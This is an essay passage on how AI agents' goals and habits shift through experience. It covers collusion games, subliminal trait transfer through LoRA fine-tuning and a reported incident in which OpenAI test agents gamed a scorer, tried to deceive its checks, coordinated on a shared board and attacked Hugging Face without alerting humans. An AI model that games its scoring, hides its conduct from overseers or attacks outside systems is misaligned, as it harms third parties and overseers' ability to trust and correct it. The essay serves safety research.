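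In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether experience could undo a habit that training had instilled. Their agents solved mathematics problems either by reasoning alone, for a penalty of 0.2 points, or by running code, for a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Running code therefore improved the expected score only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 on a hard one.

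The team trained two further versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use code. One learned from pairs of better and worse answers, the other from rewards for correct answers and for running code. Each agent first solved up to five easy problems, with the results kept in its context, and then tried the hard ones. The table shows how often the agents ran code on hard problems and how often they were right.

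| Model | Used code, no easy problems first | Used code, after five | Correct, no easy problems first | Correct, after five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained on pairs of answers | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Trained with rewards | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

Training made the agents run code more often at first, but it did not stop them from losing the habit. After five easy problems, the version trained with rewards ran code less often than the model with no extra training.

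Han and colleagues describe this as a drift towards self-interested strategies, but by their own scoring the agents ended up worse off. The version trained with rewards fell from about 2.5 points per hard problem to about 2.0, because the money it saved on code did not make up for its wrong answers. It had learned a lesson that was right for easy problems and applied it to hard ones. Biologists describe similar mismatches, but this one arose within a single agent's experience.

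### Agents that watch one another

The same team put eight agents in a game where each chose whether to collude. Colluders' money grew by 20 per cent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. After each of three rounds, every agent saw what all the others had done.

An agent that wants to maximise its expected earnings should collude if it thinks there is more than an even chance that enough others will. When success required four colluders, the original model colluded 76.8 per cent of the time, and the two versions trained not to collude did so 57.1 and 35.7 per cent of the time. If each of seven other agents has a 57.1 per cent chance of colluding, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least three will. At 35.7 per cent, the chance is 48 per cent, so even the better-trained group was close to the point at which collusion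 pays.

Collusion became more common over the rounds when two or four colluders were enough. When six or eight were needed, early failures made the agents less likely to try. As in Munshi and Myaux's model of contraception in Bangladesh, behaviour can spread while everyone's aims stay the same, because the agents are learning what others will do.

Conventions can also spread among AI agents. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had pairs of language models repeatedly choose a name for something, and rewarded them when their choices matched. Whole groups settled on one name without a leader. A group could favour a particular name even if its members showed no preference when tested alone. A committed minority could also move the rest of the group to a different name.

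Critics objected that this could be "data leakage". Researchers have run similar games with people, and the models may have reproduced results that appeared in their training data. The original team defended its findings in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) but accepted that "more work is needed". A game with unfamiliar rules would be a better test. Even if the finding holds up, the researchers supplied the goal of matching, so the models would have learned a way to meet that goal rather than a new goal, much as a driver who moves from Britain to France learns to drive on the right.

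### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Models can also pass on a preference without giving any visible example of it, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw out any reply that contains anything except numbers, then train a second model, the student, on the rest. These replies never mention cats, yet the student sometimes becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

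Nief's team found that the effect depends on how the student is trained. A common shortcut called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If *W*₀ is a grid of weights, the new grid is

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)·*BA*,

where *B* and *A* are two thin grids, *r* is their narrow dimension, called the rank, and *α* sets the size of the correction. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000, full training adjusts 16 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000.

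In one experiment, the teacher had a preference for wolves. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about its favourite animal. After training, it did so in 9.1 per cent of answers at rank 4, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. With full training, the effect disappeared. Nief's team suggests that at some ranks the student learns to match the teacher's numbers in a way that is entangled with the teacher's preference, so it also picks up the preference.

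The preference also depended heavily on the system prompt. The student that reached 50.4 per cent had the same prompt in training and testing, a sentence identifying it as Qwen. When the researchers left the prompt empty in the test, the figure fell to 12.9 per cent. Other prompts made the effect much stronger. A student whose prompt identified it as ChatGPT in both training and testing reached 97.9 per cent.

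Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way for traits to spread. Their conclusion is well supported for the models they tested. But Cloud's team found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so we don't know whether the same explanation applies to those models.

If developers train new models on the output of old ones, they can't rely on reading that output to find out which preferences it might pass on. People have nothing quite like this. A child who copies her mother's family size, for example, has seen the family.

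### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had written. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

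OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and some found a place where they could leave messages for others. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to join the attack, mostly to try to find out how the scorer worked.

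Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers that would have earned full marks. OpenAI had never set up a check on how they got those answers, but the agents believed that the scorer would read their records to find out, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive it.

### Copying and separate discovery

Almost all the agents had their own reason to want to beat the scorer, because each had a task to pass. Wijk's team had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and an agent could give more than one.

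| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared resources or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

More than once, agents discovered how to communicate with one another. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July when it replaced the system that held the board. By 8 July, new agents had started another, and a few hours later an agent that did not know about that board started the main one. The tendency to create boards therefore persisted after the wipe, but it may have come from earlier learning, since OpenAI has said that its agents were using such boards during training from May onwards.

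The attack, on the other hand, spread from a few agents to the rest. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed a method that worked. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined. Agents that arrived during the attack joined very soon after finding the board. Hundreds of agents are very unlikely to have chosen the same target by chance within a few hours.

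Small customs on the board show both processes. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent came up with the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Other agents then adopted it, and one wrote in its reasoning that it was following the new convention. A later wave of agents learned from the board how to sign messages so that nobody could impersonate them.

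It is harder to tell whether the agents took on a new aim from one another. The best candidate is a wish to help the group, which was not in their instructions. Some agents ran experiments to get information for the rest, even though this could ruin their own chances. One of them promised to take part, reasoning, "We should obey collective", but later tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it decided that fairness and the benefit to others outweighed its own remaining chances.

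The agents often gave up little by making these sacrifices, since many of the volunteers had little time left or believed that they could no longer pass their own tasks. One agent that had proposed a risky experiment to the others cancelled its own version minutes before it finished, because the experiment might have made the agent fail its task. One of OpenAI's researchers also pointed out that the company had trained agents to work together in some situations, so the messages may have brought out an existing disposition rather than created a new aim.

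A reader of a Planned Obsolescence blog post about the investigation offered a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and talking to one another helped. This accounts for most of what happened, but not for the agents that gave up a real chance of success.

Seeing what other agents did seems to have weakened the agents' scruples. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One went ahead because its task was impossible and it saw its "peers doing it". Another concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out. None alerted a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered doing so.

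Manski's reflection problem is unusually severe here. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the same model, a research system that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents had similar tasks and read the same facts, so many of them might have reached the same conclusion without influencing one another. Researchers could test this by giving fresh copies of the model the technical facts from the board but none of the encouragement, assignments or news of who had joined. Wijk's team could not run this test because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and restricted access to it.

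The investigation had other limits. The transcripts were so long that the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The team did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information, although Wijk and colleagues say they noted any omission important to their conclusions. One reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive.

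The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Until that is known for this incident, the most reasonable reading is that the agents separately wanted to beat the scorer and copied the plan to attack Hugging Face from one another. The evidence that they acquired a wish to help the group is much weaker.

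### Testing a system that keeps learning

Developers usually test a model before they release it. If its goals can form or change as it learns, as people's do on Pope's view, those tests may not predict its later goals. Similarly, a survey of 20-year-old Brazilian women in 1970 would have been a poor guide to how many children they would want at 40.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that safety training and new skills use the same weights, so a model that learns a great deal in use may overwrite what made it refuse harmful requests. The decline that Shao's team found after self-training is consistent with this. The abstract of a 2025 conference talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, similarly warns that many methods of testing and training for safety assume a model that stays the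 same. "Continual learning" means learning that continues after the initial training.

Developers can currently make safety training the last change to a model's weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that continual learning would remove this advantage, and describes three ways in which goals might then change. Developers may lose control over what a model generalises from its experience. A model may reason about its own aims and revise them to make them more consistent, as Rigoli suggests people do. Or goals may spread between copies that share a memory or learn from the same data.

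Rare events matter much more when agents share what they learn. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a harmful shortcut in a given week. A week-long test of 50 copies would miss it 95 per cent of the time. With 1,200 copies in use, there would be a 70 per cent chance that at least one found it in a week. Only one or two copies would misbehave if they worked alone, but all of them might if they shared their notes.

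In *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is mainly concerned with autonomous learning, in which a system works out new ideas for itself and judges whether they make sense, as human scientists do. The world often corrects a learner's false beliefs, as when a bridge built on bad physics falls down. But nothing may correct the learner when it decides how its old goals apply to new ideas. Byrnes nevertheless thinks human evolution is not a great analogy for AI development.

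A reader replied to Byrnes that if abilities improve smoothly, developers can learn from each generation of models and add what was missing before building the next, though AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement could disrupt this process. Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on their book's website, they accept that researchers can test an arrangement while failure would be harmless, but say it has only one chance to work once failure would be fatal.

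Another reply is that developers can keep testing after release, record every change and undo the bad ones. The case of the customer-service agent supports this. A single test before release would have missed the change in its behaviour, but tests every ten rounds caught it, and the logs showed which refund had caused it. Deleting an agent's notes can also undo bad changes, since Shao's team found no unsafe behaviour without them. Changes to weights are harder to repair by further training, but a developer that has saved the old weights can restore them and lose only what the model has learned since.

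This reply depends on catching the change in time. In an essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, a researcher argues that some known technique could probably detect dangerous aims before they caused irreversible harm, though not necessarily before release. The Hugging Face attack suggests that the time for detection may be short. It grew from one working method to hundreds of participants within hours, while the agents were developing ways to falsify their own records.

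Learning can also improve an agent's behaviour. The agents in the collusion game stopped colluding when it failed. Shao's team reduced unsafe choices in the handwritten cases from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent by telling models to treat their memories as references and decide for themselves. But experience corrects an agent only if bad behaviour has bad results for it, and in the customer-service simulation the unreasonable refund earned a high rating.

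Many models now in use keep the same weights after release, which rules out some of these changes. Testers can therefore try one fixed model with many different notes, histories and messages from other agents, including misleading ones, but they can't try every combination. The agents on the message board changed what they were doing because of text that nobody at OpenAI had written.
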